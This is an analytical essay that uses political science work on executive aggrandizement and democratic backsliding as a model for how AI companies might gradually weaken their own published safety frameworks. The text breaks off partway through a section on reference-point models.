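# Executive Aggrandizement as a Model for the Gradual Erosion of AI Companies' Safety Frameworks

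## What is executive aggrandizement, and what is a lab safety framework?

Executive aggrandizement is a political science term for a slow way of damaging a democracy. An elected leader stays in office and uses legal channels to weaken the checks on their own power one at a time. A check is any person, body or rule that can block, delay or expose a decision by those in charge. A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them.

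Governments and AI companies are very different organisations, and no published study appears to directly compare erosion in the two. The comparison is a model to test, and parts of it may fail. In both, people hold power under written rules that they can also change, and the comparison starts from this one resemblance.

### Backsliding and executive aggrandizement

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo defines democratic backsliding as the state-led weakening or removal of any of the political institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Because this definition covers many institutions and many kinds of attackers, from monarchs to soldiers, Bermeo divides backsliding into six types. Classic coups, executive coups and blatant election-day vote fraud had become rarer since the Cold War. "Promissory" coups, whose leaders pledge to hold elections soon,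 had persisted, while executive aggrandizement and the long-range manipulation of elections were on the rise.

In an executive coup, a freely elected leader suspends the constitution and takes power in one move. In executive aggrandizement, the leader makes a series of institutional changes, and may do so by calling a referendum, convening a newly elected constitutional assembly, or working through a legislature or court in which supporters have gained a majority. For Bermeo, the defining feature of aggrandizement is that each change either goes to some sort of vote or comes as a legal decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the product of a democratic mandate.

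An observer therefore learns little from the fact that a change was lawful. Bermeo points out that established democracies frequently revise their election and media laws, and it is often hard to prove that a particular revision has a bad purpose. The usual result is also hard to classify. Gradual change across a limited set of institutions sometimes produces an outright dictatorship, but more often it produces an ambiguous or hybrid system where elections still take place and courts still sit.

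In *Trash-Talking Democracy*, Susan Stokes (2024) describes democratic decay in terms of damage to two kinds of accountability. Vertical accountability is voters' ability to assess what incumbents have done and re-elect or remove them. The press and civil society organisations are part of it, because voters cannot judge what they never hear about. Horizontal accountability is the ability of other public bodies, such as high courts, the legislature and watchdog agencies, to monitor a president or prime minister and potentially block actions that would violate legal or constitutional standards.

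Stokes defines erosion as a substantial decline in vertical and horizontal accountability that results from purposeful efforts by the chief executive. She excludes failed attempts and any loosening of accountability that is practically necessary and presumably temporary, such as during an international conflict. An isolated overreach does not qualify either, since eroders act against many sources of accountability at once. Conventional leaders also sidestep legislatures, threaten to pack courts and go to war without approval, and in Stokes's account many have done so without any general decline in accountability.

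Stokes's definition requires intent, while Bermeo focuses on what state actors do to institutions and allows that some of them dismantle existing institutions with the aim of deepening democracy. A company that loosened its own rules in good faith, step by step, could resemble Bermeo's pattern without meeting Stokes's test. Outsiders can compare two versions of a document much more easily than they can find out why an executive wanted the second one.

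### What a safety framework commits a company to

Most frameworks centre on what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as if-then commitments, in which the developer takes a stated action if a model reaches a stated capability. More generally, a commitment is any statement in a framework that binds the developer to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the if-then idea, works through a four-part example about chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

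1. The developer sets a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Here a model crosses it when it could coach a malicious person without deep expertise to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky offers "greater than 10 percent" as one reading of "substantial".
2. The developer runs an evaluation to find out whether the model is near the threshold. Nobody can carry out the real experiment, so testers use substitutes. Some set people laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in. More often they ask the model questions that are easier than the real job, on the reasoning that a model which fails those is unlikely to manage the rest.
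3. If the model has the capability, the developer must put safeguards in place. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined user who wants the dangerous advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them.
4. If the developer cannot meet those conditions, it does not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. In practice this probably means that it pauses further development once warning signs appear.

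The last item is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or delay release if the required safeguards are not ready. It can be the most expensive commitment in the document, since it may hold back a product while competitors sell theirs. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" for the case where a developer outside the system is close to building something more capable. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run.

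Real frameworks follow this outline unevenly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a count by METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, which found that nine of twelve published policies contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. The consequences also vary in strength. Bengio and colleagues list the consequences that twelve developers attached to their risk tiers, and the entries for the highest tier at five of them show the range.

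| Developer | Highest tier | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt further development until safeguards and security controls meet the matching standard |
| Meta | Critical | Stop development |
| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | No public deployment without appropriate mitigations |
| Microsoft | High or critical | Further review and mitigations |
| NVIDIA | Model risk score 5 | Detailed risk assessment, with approval from an independent committee |

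A company that reaches the top tier may thus have to stop work, or it may have to convene a committee. Wording can also soften a requirement to halt. Under Google DeepMind's first framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols" if mitigations were not ready. The second option gives the company more discretion than the first.

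### Where frameworks came from, and who controls them

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a "beta" of its Preparedness Framework, which it described as "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called exploratory and expected to "evolve significantly". The developers announced from the start that they would revise these documents, so a revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

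The practice spread days later at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen technology companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and those without a framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The signatories also promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve signatories that have published a policy. The other eight still had none in late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

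Two jurisdictions have since given the documents some legal weight, though developers still write them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and to publish a justification within thirty days of any material modification.

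The company also applies and amends the text. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and an early entry shows how these roles combine. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several small lapses, including finishing its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be right, since three months is not long for difficult tests, but the company that missed the deadline was also the one that extended it. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed both the lapse and the change, though readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether the change improved the policy or weakened it. Other amendments have tightened the policy. Version 3.2, in April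 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governance bodies, the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers.

OpenAI provides a more pressing case. On August 7, 2026, the company reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its framework had called for a halt to further development at the "critical" tier until safeguards met the matching standard. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. The timing does not show whether the new rules would be weaker or stronger, but the same company set the threshold, judged how near its own model had come to it, and then reopened the rules.

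The comparison between AI developers and states is imperfect. A president who wants a looser election law needs a cooperative legislature, a referendum, or a constitutional power of decree that someone else granted, whereas a developer wrote its own rule. Bermeo's defining feature, a vote or a decree by an elected official, also has no obvious counterpart in a company whose executives the public did not elect. If the model is useful for AI developers, it will be because of the other half of her definition, in which those in charge weaken constraints one by one through accepted procedures while the institution survives.

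### Staying in place without constraining

A safety framework might remain published, in force and regularly updated after it has stopped constraining the company's decisions. A framework constrains a decision when it leads the company to take a burdensome step that it would otherwise have skipped or put off. Some frameworks have plausibly done this. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out a crossed threshold, and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. A framework that had lost its force would no longer lead to such decisions, or would require only what the company had already decided to do on other grounds. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

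A company could weaken its framework by changing the text. In the weapons example, it might raise the threshold from modest help to decisive help, replace "must" with "may", or delete the promise to pause. Each edit goes through the company's own amendment procedure and can come with a reason. This is the closest parallel to a leader who amends a constitution clause by clause.

A lab could also keep the wording of its framework and change how it interprets or applies it. "Substantial chance" has no fixed value, and testers can only measure proxies for the event they are worried about. Suppose a model scores high on a test of weapons knowledge. The people in charge may conclude that it has memorised similar questions, which does happen, or that the existing safeguards are good enough. Either judgement may be correct at the time, but a series of such judgements, all in the same direction, could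 still make the threshold impossible to cross. Some clauses explicitly allow this kind of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Anthropic's policy on capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, in which the company declined to set thresholds in advance and left them to "a future iteration of this policy".

The remaining route is to weaken the people who run the evaluations, report unwelcome results and tell product teams to wait. A company can do this without changing the framework's text or its official interpretation, by shrinking the team, shortening its testing time or moving the final decision to someone with a launch date to meet. Governments have an equivalent. Stokes lists cutting public bodies' funds and staffing them with loyalists among the standard tactics of leaders who erode democracies. Companies reorganise for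 many ordinary reasons, though, and a smaller safety team does not prove that anyone wanted weaker safety. Outsiders can compare two versions of a framework, but they mostly depend on the company, its employees and the press to learn what happened in the meeting where someone judged a test result, or what happened to the person who objected.

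## How do elected leaders weaken checks step by step, and how does this differ from a coup?

Governments leave a much fuller public record than companies do. Anyone can read a statute or a referendum result, so scholars can put a leader's changes in order and see what each one made possible. Elected leaders from widely different regions and ideologies have used many of the same methods, and some copied one another.

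### The recurring steps

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele told the Center on National Security that these leaders usually win their first election freely and fairly. To weaken checks by lawful means, they then need control of the legislature. Hugo Chávez lacked it when he won Venezuela's presidency in 1998 from outside the two main parties, so he summoned a constituent assembly to write a new constitution. Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) reports that the rules Chávez designed for electing the assembly turned 60 percent of the vote into 95 percent of the seats. The new constitution abolished the senate, which had been an important constraint on the president.

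Rafael Correa took the same route after he won Ecuador's presidency in 2006, with each victory giving him the votes or powers he needed for the next change. In Bermeo's account, 82 percent of voters backed his proposal for an assembly, which then sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its lawmaking. A new constitution won 64 percent approval in 2008, and Correa then changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. His government also cut poverty and inequality sharply, which won him support. In 2013 his party won 73 percent of the seats, while its strongest competitor won less than 9 percent. A two-thirds majority could amend the constitution, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits.

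Leaders who have the legislature's support then turn to the courts, election commissions, prosecutors and media regulators that decide whether the government has kept to the rules. They usually keep these bodies but change who appoints the members, how many there are, how long they serve and when they retire. Orbán's government in Hungary, for example, lengthened the terms of the people it appointed so that their influence would outlast a normal period in office.

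They also rewrite the substantive rules, often in terms vague enough to give officials wide discretion. Under Correa, Ecuador made journalists legally liable for information the authorities did not consider "true, verified, opportune [and] contextualized". The state could also dissolve any citizens' organisation it judged to have departed from its original purpose. A government does not have to use such powers often, because the threat of them deters editors and organisers.

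Day to day, leaders then rely largely on selective enforcement. Scheppele cites the political scientist Javier Corrales, who found that Chávez pushed new laws through parliament, changed the interpretation of existing ones and declined to enforce those that hindered him. Elsewhere, opponents have lost jobs or faced eviction over small technical violations, and critical newspapers have lost their advertising and then passed to pro-government owners. Constitutional courts rarely remedy these harms because most protect people from torture or imprisonment without trial but recognise no right to a job, a lease or an advertising contract.

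Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, in *Backsliding* (2021), propose three causal mechanisms behind sequences like these. Polarisation makes voters more willing to forgive their own side's leader. Changes in the party system give that leader a legislative majority. The small size of each step then divides and disorients the opposition. The legislative majority is the easiest of the three to observe, and in Ecuador and Hungary it came before the largest changes. Polarisation is harder to place in the sequence because leaders also deepen it when they attack the courts and the press.

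Leaders can weaken checks in this way without a master plan. Bermeo notes that media criticism, street protests, and the decisions of legislators and judges had driven Correa's three elected predecessors from office early. A president who had seen this had defensive reasons to weaken all of those forces. The effect on accountability could be much the same as if he had intended from the start to stay in power indefinitely.

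### Turkey, from 2002 to 2017

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan led his Justice and Development Party to a large victory in 2002 and won a bigger share of the vote in 2007 and again in 2011. Parliament passed more than 500 laws in his first two years, and Bermeo picks out the ones that weakened accountability. In 2004 a revised penal code allowed prosecutors to charge journalists for discussing subjects the state deemed controversial. Defamation laws followed, and Erdoğan himself used them against critics. Other laws made it easier to block websites and identify internet users. Many media companies belonged to conglomerates that relied on government contracts, so owners had their own reasons to restrain their reporters. During the Gezi Park protests of 2013 alone, owners fired more than 80 journalists.

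Erdoğan turned to the courts next. In 2010 he put some two dozen constitutional changes to a single referendum, and voters approved them. The president gained the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. As Scheppele points out, the court also gained jurisdiction over many more cases, so observers could read the change as support for an overworked institution or as an attempt to capture it. The government also had a grievance, because in 2008 the same court had come within one vote of banning the governing party. Bermeo reports that even critics saw "a democratizing edge" in measures that challenged the old military and civilian elites.

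In 2014, a law in Turkey let the justice minister appoint members directly to the High Council of Judges and control the board that disciplines judges. Within six months, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Another law allowed the National Intelligence Organization, whose head the president appoints, to collect data from any entity in the country without a judge's permission or later review.

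Erdoğan went from prime minister to president that same year, gaining the appointment powers that the 2010 referendum had given to the presidency. In April 2017 another referendum abolished the post of prime minister, gave the president all executive power, including broad power to issue decrees, and strengthened his control over judicial appointments. It passed by 51 percent to 49, under a state of emergency that followed a failed military coup. According to Scheppele, the changes allowed him to stay in office until 2029 and perhaps until 2034.

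In Turkey, the order of events mattered more than any single provision. A parliamentary majority put the 2010 package to voters, the package expanded the president's powers, and Erdoğan then became president and expanded them further. The country still had a parliament, a constitutional court and contested elections afterward, but the balance of power had changed greatly.

### Hungary and "autocratic legalism"

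Scheppele uses the term "autocratic legalism" for cases in which leaders combine an electoral mandate with constitutional and legal change to remove limits on their own power. The term depends on a distinction between legalism and constitutionalism. A law can easily satisfy legalism, which requires only that lawmakers follow the correct procedure, and still violate constitutionalism, which also requires the law to respect the principles the constitution exists to protect, such as minority rights and checks on those in power.

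Hungary after 2010 is Scheppele's model case. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won 68 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote. Hungary's single-chamber parliament could amend the constitution with one two-thirds vote, so the new government could change any law in the country. In its first term, it wrote a new constitution and thousands of pages of legislation, including laws that affected the independence of the judiciary, the prosecutor's office, the tax authority, the media and the election commission. Changes to parliamentary procedure prevented opposition members from speaking on the floor or offering amendments.

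The government took three years to capture the Constitutional Court. It enlarged the court and, in the same reform, let individuals petition it directly when they believed the state had violated their rights. More petitions would require more judges, so the two changes justified each other. The new seats also gave the governing party's appointees control of the court.

The Hungarian government lowered the retirement age for judges, which left nearly half of the lower-court presidencies vacant for it to fill. So many fell vacant because judges rose through a civil-service career and the most senior among them led the courts. Many democracies adjust judges' retirement age, so a reader who saw only the clause lowering it would find little to object to. The effect depended on how Hungary promoted its judges and on who would choose their replacements.

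Scheppele makes the same argument about election law. American states often gerrymander, drawing district lines to favour one party. But the fifty states draw their maps separately, each must keep its districts nearly equal in population, and courts review some of the worst cases. Germany lets district populations differ from the average by up to 15 percent, but this does little harm because party-list seats are distributed in strict proportion to the national vote. A government that combines American gerrymandering with Germany's unequal districts, but leaves out both countries' safeguards, can produce a result that neither country would allow.

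Suppose there are 1,000 voters, two parties and ten seats. With equal districts of 100 voters, a governing party that draws the map can win six seats by 51 votes to 49 and pack its opponents into the other four, where it gets only 20 votes each. That gives it a majority of seats with 386 votes, or 38.6 percent of the total. If district sizes can vary by up to 15 percent, the party can shrink its six winnable districts to 90 voters each and expand the other four to 115. It then wins the six by 46 votes to 44, gets 20 votes in each of the others, and keeps its majority with only 356 votes. In this example, the way the map is drawn lowers the vote share the party needs by much more than the unequal district sizes, which lower it by three percentage points. A proportional correction like Germany's would have given the majority to the other party in both cases.

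The actual Hungarian rules were more complicated, but Scheppele reports that the governing party kept its two-thirds majority in 2014 with a smaller share of the vote. Leaders who legislate this way can usually answer critics by pointing to a respectable democracy with the same rule. Poland's government claimed that all of its judicial reforms came from the laws of another EU member, which it did not name. Such comparisons may be accurate, but a better one would include the other rules that kept the provision harmless in the country it came from.

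This partly answers Bermeo's warning that a harmful purpose is hard to prove. An analyst can often show what a set of provisions does together without proving why anyone wanted it. Scheppele looks for a concerted and sustained attack on the institutions whose job is to check the leader, and Hungary fits that description well. But when a government passes thousands of pages of law, a critic who expects to find a pattern could assemble one from unrelated reforms. Analysts can guard against this by tracing a specific effect, such as who filled the vacant court presidencies, instead of counting suspicious changes. The same caution applies to a safety framework that a company has revised many times.

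### How an executive coup differs

Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, announced on television on 5 April 1992 that he was dissolving Congress and suspending parts of the constitution, and troops took up positions around the legislature. His party held only a minority of the seats, so he could not easily have taken the route Orbán later took. Most Peruvians told pollsters they approved. The strongest pressure came from abroad. The United States suspended aid, and the Organization of American States pushed for a return to elections. Peruvians elected a new constituent congress that November and approved a new constitution in 1993. Fujimori stayed in office until 2000.

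| | Executive coup | Executive aggrandizement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One decisive move | A series of changes, usually over several years |
| Legality | The leader suspends the constitution | The leader uses statutes, referendums and lawful decrees |
| Visibility | An announcement, a date and often soldiers | Technical changes, many with a plausible reason |
| Typical resistance | Immediate refusal or foreign sanctions, if resistance comes | Separate objections from the groups that each change affects |
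| Usual end state | Openly authoritarian rule, sometimes followed by managed elections | A hybrid system, which may later become an autocracy |

Coups probably meet more resistance than gradual erosion largely because they are more visible. Scheppele argues that twentieth-century history taught people to watch for emergency decrees, mass arrests and tanks, and that newer autocrats avoid all of these. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, legislators knew at once what had happened and voted to end it within hours. When a government changes how judges are appointed, there is no comparable moment when the threat becomes obvious. Bermeo adds that judges and journalists are the most likely to protest, and that leaders can dismiss them as special interests or defenders of a discredited old order. Foreign governments are also in an awkward position,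 since criticizing a law passed by an elected parliament can look like an attack on national sovereignty.

Bermeo bases her finding that executive coups have become rarer on a count of five in the 1990s (Peru in 1992, Armenia and Belarus in 1995, Zambia in 1996 and Haiti in 1999) and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Six events are too few to establish much of a trend, and such coups have not disappeared. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes Tunisian president Kais Saied's 2021 seizure of power as a self-coup, and Yoon's attempt would have been another had it succeeded.

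Speed has become a less reliable way to tell executive aggrandizement from a coup. Nord and colleagues use ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that relies largely on country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. Hungary's score fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025. The United States' score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025 alone, which Nord and colleagues call the most rapid executive aggrandizement in modern history. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger fall in one year, five after military coups and one, Tunisia, after a self-coup.

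V-Dem's steering committee gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score in 2025, so even the high estimate is well below the 2024 figure. V-Dem reports the largest declines in oversight of the executive, the rule of law, individual liberties and freedom of expression. Ratings of elections hardly moved, partly because experts reassess them only in election years. If these ratings are roughly right, aggrandizement can happen quickly. It is defined by its use of legal means, and a leader with enough lawful authority may be able to complete it in less than a decade.

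Gradual change can also turn a democracy into an autocracy instead of leaving it in a stable state between the two. V-Dem researchers call a country "autocratizing" if it is becoming substantially less democratic, whatever its starting point. Of the 44 countries on their list for 2025, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those (54 percent) are now autocracies. That percentage is a poor estimate of the risk that a typical backsliding democracy faces. The list leaves out countries that have already recovered, which raises the figure, and eight of the 13 remaining democracies joined the list only this year or last, which may lower it. Some of the 44 declines came from military coups.

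Bermeo considers the present mix of backsliding preferable to the old one, because gradual change leaves in place some institutions that can correct others. While some electoral competition survives, opponents can regain power. But aggrandizement tends to happen where a majority already supports the leader and the opposition is weak, so gathering the numbers to reverse it is "especially hard". She gave two hopeful examples from late 2015. In Ecuador, Correa did leave office, though his protégé succeeded him. In Venezuela, the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature, but within a few years Scheppele no longer counted the country among the world's democracies. Hungarian voters, by contrast, removed Orbán in 2026, as the European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary* recounts.

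Peru's democracy has since declined in another way. Nord and colleagues attribute its recent backsliding to political instability and a powerful legislature, and count seven presidents since 2021, only one of whom voters had elected directly to the post. Checks can erode without a strong executive, and a model of executive aggrandizement would misdescribe a case like this.

### Is backsliding becoming more common?

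Bermeo supports her claims about coups and election fraud with figures, but she relies on examples to show the rise of executive aggrandizement. Political scientists have since argued over whether the world as a whole has become less democratic, and much of the debate is about the experts who rate countries' democracy.

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) uses indicators that require little judgement, such as whether the governing party lost an election. It found that the rate at which governing parties lose has stayed roughly flat since about 2000, and that the winners' share of votes and seats has, if anything, fallen. If leaders were successfully entrenching themselves, incumbents should be losing less often.

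They also examined term limits, constitutional rules and press freedom. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached their term limits 234 times. Incumbents seriously tried to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. The share of countries with constitutional rules on succession and on dismissing a leader rose slightly. The evidence on the press was mixed, as governments jailed more journalists after 2000 but killings of journalists fell from about 2008.

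To explain why expert ratings declined anyway, Little and Meng propose that the experts' standards may have shifted together. In their model, the change in the average score has two parts:

change in average score = real change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias

V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for experts who are consistently harsh or lenient, but it assumes that each expert's tendencies don't change over time. If years of alarming news made all of them stricter at once, the average rating would fall even if nothing else had changed. Little and Meng acknowledge that leaders may have moved to subtler methods that objective indicators miss, but they think shared bias explains at least part of the gap between those indicators and the expert ratings.

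V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the objective indicators measure something else. They found a correlation of only 0.16 between Little and Meng's index and V-Dem's electoral index among the more democratic country-years. On V-Dem's data, 32 countries were clearly less democratic in 2022 than in 2012, and 11 were clearly more democratic. Freedom House, which also rates countries, replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that the disagreement comes from the range of indicators each side uses.

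Little and Meng's constitutional measure records whether a country has term limits and rules for succession and dismissal. It would not register Hungary's lower retirement age for judges or its larger constitutional court. Leaders of the kind Scheppele describes keep the visible institutions but change how they work, so an indicator based on those institutions is likely to miss this kind of aggrandizement.

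Little and Meng, however, raise a good question in their reply to the critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*. Leaders weaken courts and the press largely to hold on to power, so why has their success not shown up in election results, as it eventually should? Perhaps attempts have not become more common, or perhaps voters punish the leaders who make them. Little and Meng add that none of the critics disputed their finding on electoral competition. One of the responses, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, used observable facts to predict the experts' scores. By Little and Meng's account, it produced almost the same trend as their own index, with a decline well within the margin of error.

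Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, also tested directly whether experts' pessimism about democracy worldwide affects how they rate their own country. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those working on the 2024 data, and 88 percent believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked a randomly chosen half about the global trend first and then about their own country, and reversed the order for the rest. Such an effect should lead the experts asked about the world first to rate their own country's trend lower.

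The experts who began with the global question gave their country an average of 0.31, against 0.35 for the others, on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The survey also asked about trends in local restaurant quality, and there the global question detectably lowered the average, from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep global pessimism out of judgements in their own field even when it affects their view of something unrelated.

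This is evidence against a simple mood effect, but it is not conclusive. The confidence interval for the democracy question runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so an effect as large as the one on restaurants remains possible. The experiment also tests a brief reminder, given to people who already think about democracy for a living. Little and Meng are concerned about a slow change in everyone's standards, and changing the order of two questions cannot reproduce the effect of ten years of news coverage.

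The latest figures do not point in one direction either:

- Freedom House recorded its twentieth consecutive year of global decline in 2025. Gorokhovskaia, Grothe and Slipowitz report that freedom deteriorated in 54 countries and improved in 35. They add that 76 of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005 have remained so.
- The Economist Intelligence Unit found that the decline had stopped after eight years. According to Democracy Without Borders, in *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says*, its global score rose by 0.02 points, and nearly three quarters of countries improved or stayed the same.
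- V-Dem's steering committee reports more falls than rises since 2015, but says that most countries are about as democratic as they were then.
- Nord and colleagues, who use the same V-Dem data, write that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level.

The last two statements are compatible because one counts every country equally and the other weights countries by population. The equally weighted average on the Liberal Democracy Index is about 10 percent below its 2012 peak and back to its 1995 level. The population-weighted average is 30 percent below its 2003 peak, and India accounts for much of that fall. Both methods are valid, but the population-weighted return to the 1978 level reflects where people live more than how many governments have changed.

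The number of autocratizing countries fell from 50 in 2021 to 44 in 2025, but this may overstate the improvement. Nord and colleagues remove a country from the list when its scores stop falling, so Russia and Turkey left it after they became stable autocracies. They also warn that later data may raise the 2025 count, because their method identifies a new case only once small annual declines add up to a substantial one.

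Over the past decade, more countries have declined than improved on the broader expert measures of democracy, while electoral competition worldwide has held roughly steady. The average decline since 2012 is statistically significant in V-Dem's data, but a significance test cannot detect a bias that all the experts share, so it is still unclear how much of the measured decline is real.

The evidence for individual cases is much stronger. Little and Meng accept that backsliding has occurred in Hungary and Venezuela, and say their argument about averages does not challenge any particular case. Nobody needs an expert rating to establish that Turkey's president gained the power to name 14 of 17 judges, or that Hungary lowered its judges' retirement age. The comparison with AI companies requires only that some elected leaders have weakened the checks on them through a series of lawful changes,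 as several clearly have. It would hold even if the practice were no more common now than it was twenty years ago.

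## Why do those who could object let small steps pass?

The people who lose from a leader's changes usually outnumber the leader, and some of them have the legal power to stop the process. Game theorists have tried to explain how the small steps that Haggard and Kaufman describe can divide these people. They use formal models, which specify what each actor wants and knows, to work out what each would do. Such a model cannot prove that a mechanism operated in Hungary or Turkey, but its assumptions show who it applies to. Most of these models describe voters, whose information and stakes differ from those of courts, auditors and company directors.

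### Waiting for others to object

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. A ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one to stay in power. If both groups challenge a violation, the ruler loses power, but if only one does, the violation stands and that group is worse off for having challenged it. Each group therefore wants to resist only when it expects the other to join in. The ruler can make joint resistance less likely by taking from one group and sharing the proceeds with the other.

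A simplified version of the choice facing one person is:

object if (chance that enough others join) × (loss the objection would prevent) > cost of objecting

The size of a violation affects both terms on the left. When Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Peru's Congress, the loss was large and everyone knew that everyone else had seen it. A lower retirement age for judges harms most people very little, and a judge who protests cannot tell whether journalists, lawyers and opposition parties regard it as a violation. In Weingast's model, citizens need to agree on where the limits lie so that they recognise a breach at the same moment. Officials then respect the limits out of self-interest, because they expect a joint reaction. A leader who takes only steps that people disagree about may face many complaints but no joint resistance.

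Professional overseers should find it easier to coordinate than millions of voters do, because nine judges or five directors can talk before they decide. They still have to agree that someone has crossed a line, and a member who objects alone may lose influence or the next appointment. The coordination problem probably applies most to overseers who sit in separate bodies and each see only part of what the leader is doing.

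### Not knowing what the leader wants

Even if citizens could coordinate perfectly, they would still have to decide what a change meant. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government whose reform may open the way to later abuses. Citizens must decide whether to replace the government without knowing its intentions. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sets out the mathematics of an earlier version of the model.

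The incumbent is either an "ideologue", who wants a radical policy and needs institutional reform to achieve it, or a "closet autocrat", who wants the same policy but also power for its own sake. The incumbent knows which, but voters know only the probability, α, that they have an autocrat. The incumbent proposes a reform of size ρ, between 0 and 1, which permits policy changes of up to ρ. Voters then keep the incumbent or bring in a challenger who would leave policy at 0.

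Voters have an ideal policy, β, and lose the square of the distance between it and the actual policy. If the incumbent is an autocrat, they lose a further ρ². Both types would use all the authority they obtained, so the actual policy equals ρ. When both propose the same reform, these payoffs imply that voters keep the incumbent as long as:

(ρ − β)² + αρ² ≤ β², which simplifies to ρ ≤ 2β / (1 + α)

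Voters with an ideal policy of 0.3 would accept a reform of up to 0.5 if they put the chance of an autocrat at 20 percent, and up to 0.4 if they put it at 50 percent. Even if they were nearly certain, they would still accept a reform of up to about 0.3, because they also want the policy that the reform permits.

An autocrat who understands this can propose the largest reform that voters will tolerate, and an ideologue has reason to do the same. Because both make the same proposal, voters learn nothing from it and may discover which type they have only after the reform has made that person stronger. Voters can set a stricter limit that a closet autocrat would not accept, but they then give up some of the policy change they wanted. This can happen even when voters care about democracy. Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland clearly supported the model's implications.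 Grillo and colleagues add that a country whose citizens think backsliding unlikely is more exposed to it, other things being equal, because a low α raises the limit on what voters will tolerate.

Voters may also let a leader weaken democracy even when they understand what is happening. In a model by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski, which Grillo and colleagues describe, voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a poor leader. In each period, the incumbent can raise the probability of staying in office against the voters' will. If the current challenger is worse than the incumbent, voters must choose between better policy now and the ability to remove the incumbent later. They keep supporting a popular incumbent, who always subverts democracy. An unpopular incumbent expects to lose their support anyway and can hope to stay in office only through manipulation. Backsliding is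 therefore most likely when the incumbent is either very popular or very unpopular.

A professional overseer usually knows more about a leader's motives than a voter does. But experts also struggle to prove a harmful purpose, and what they know about motives only partly determines whether they object. In Chiopris and colleagues' model, the largest reform a person will accept falls with their suspicion of the leader (α) and rises with their agreement with the leader's goals (β). An overseer who shares those goals will therefore accept a larger reform at any given level of suspicion.

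### Judging a step against what one feared

Grillo and Prato, in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, begin with citizens who mostly dislike violations of democratic norms and ask how a leader could gain support by committing one. The leader first chooses whether to challenge a norm and then how far to press the challenge. Citizens form their expectations between those two decisions. Afterwards they judge the leader by the outcome and by how it compares with what they expected:

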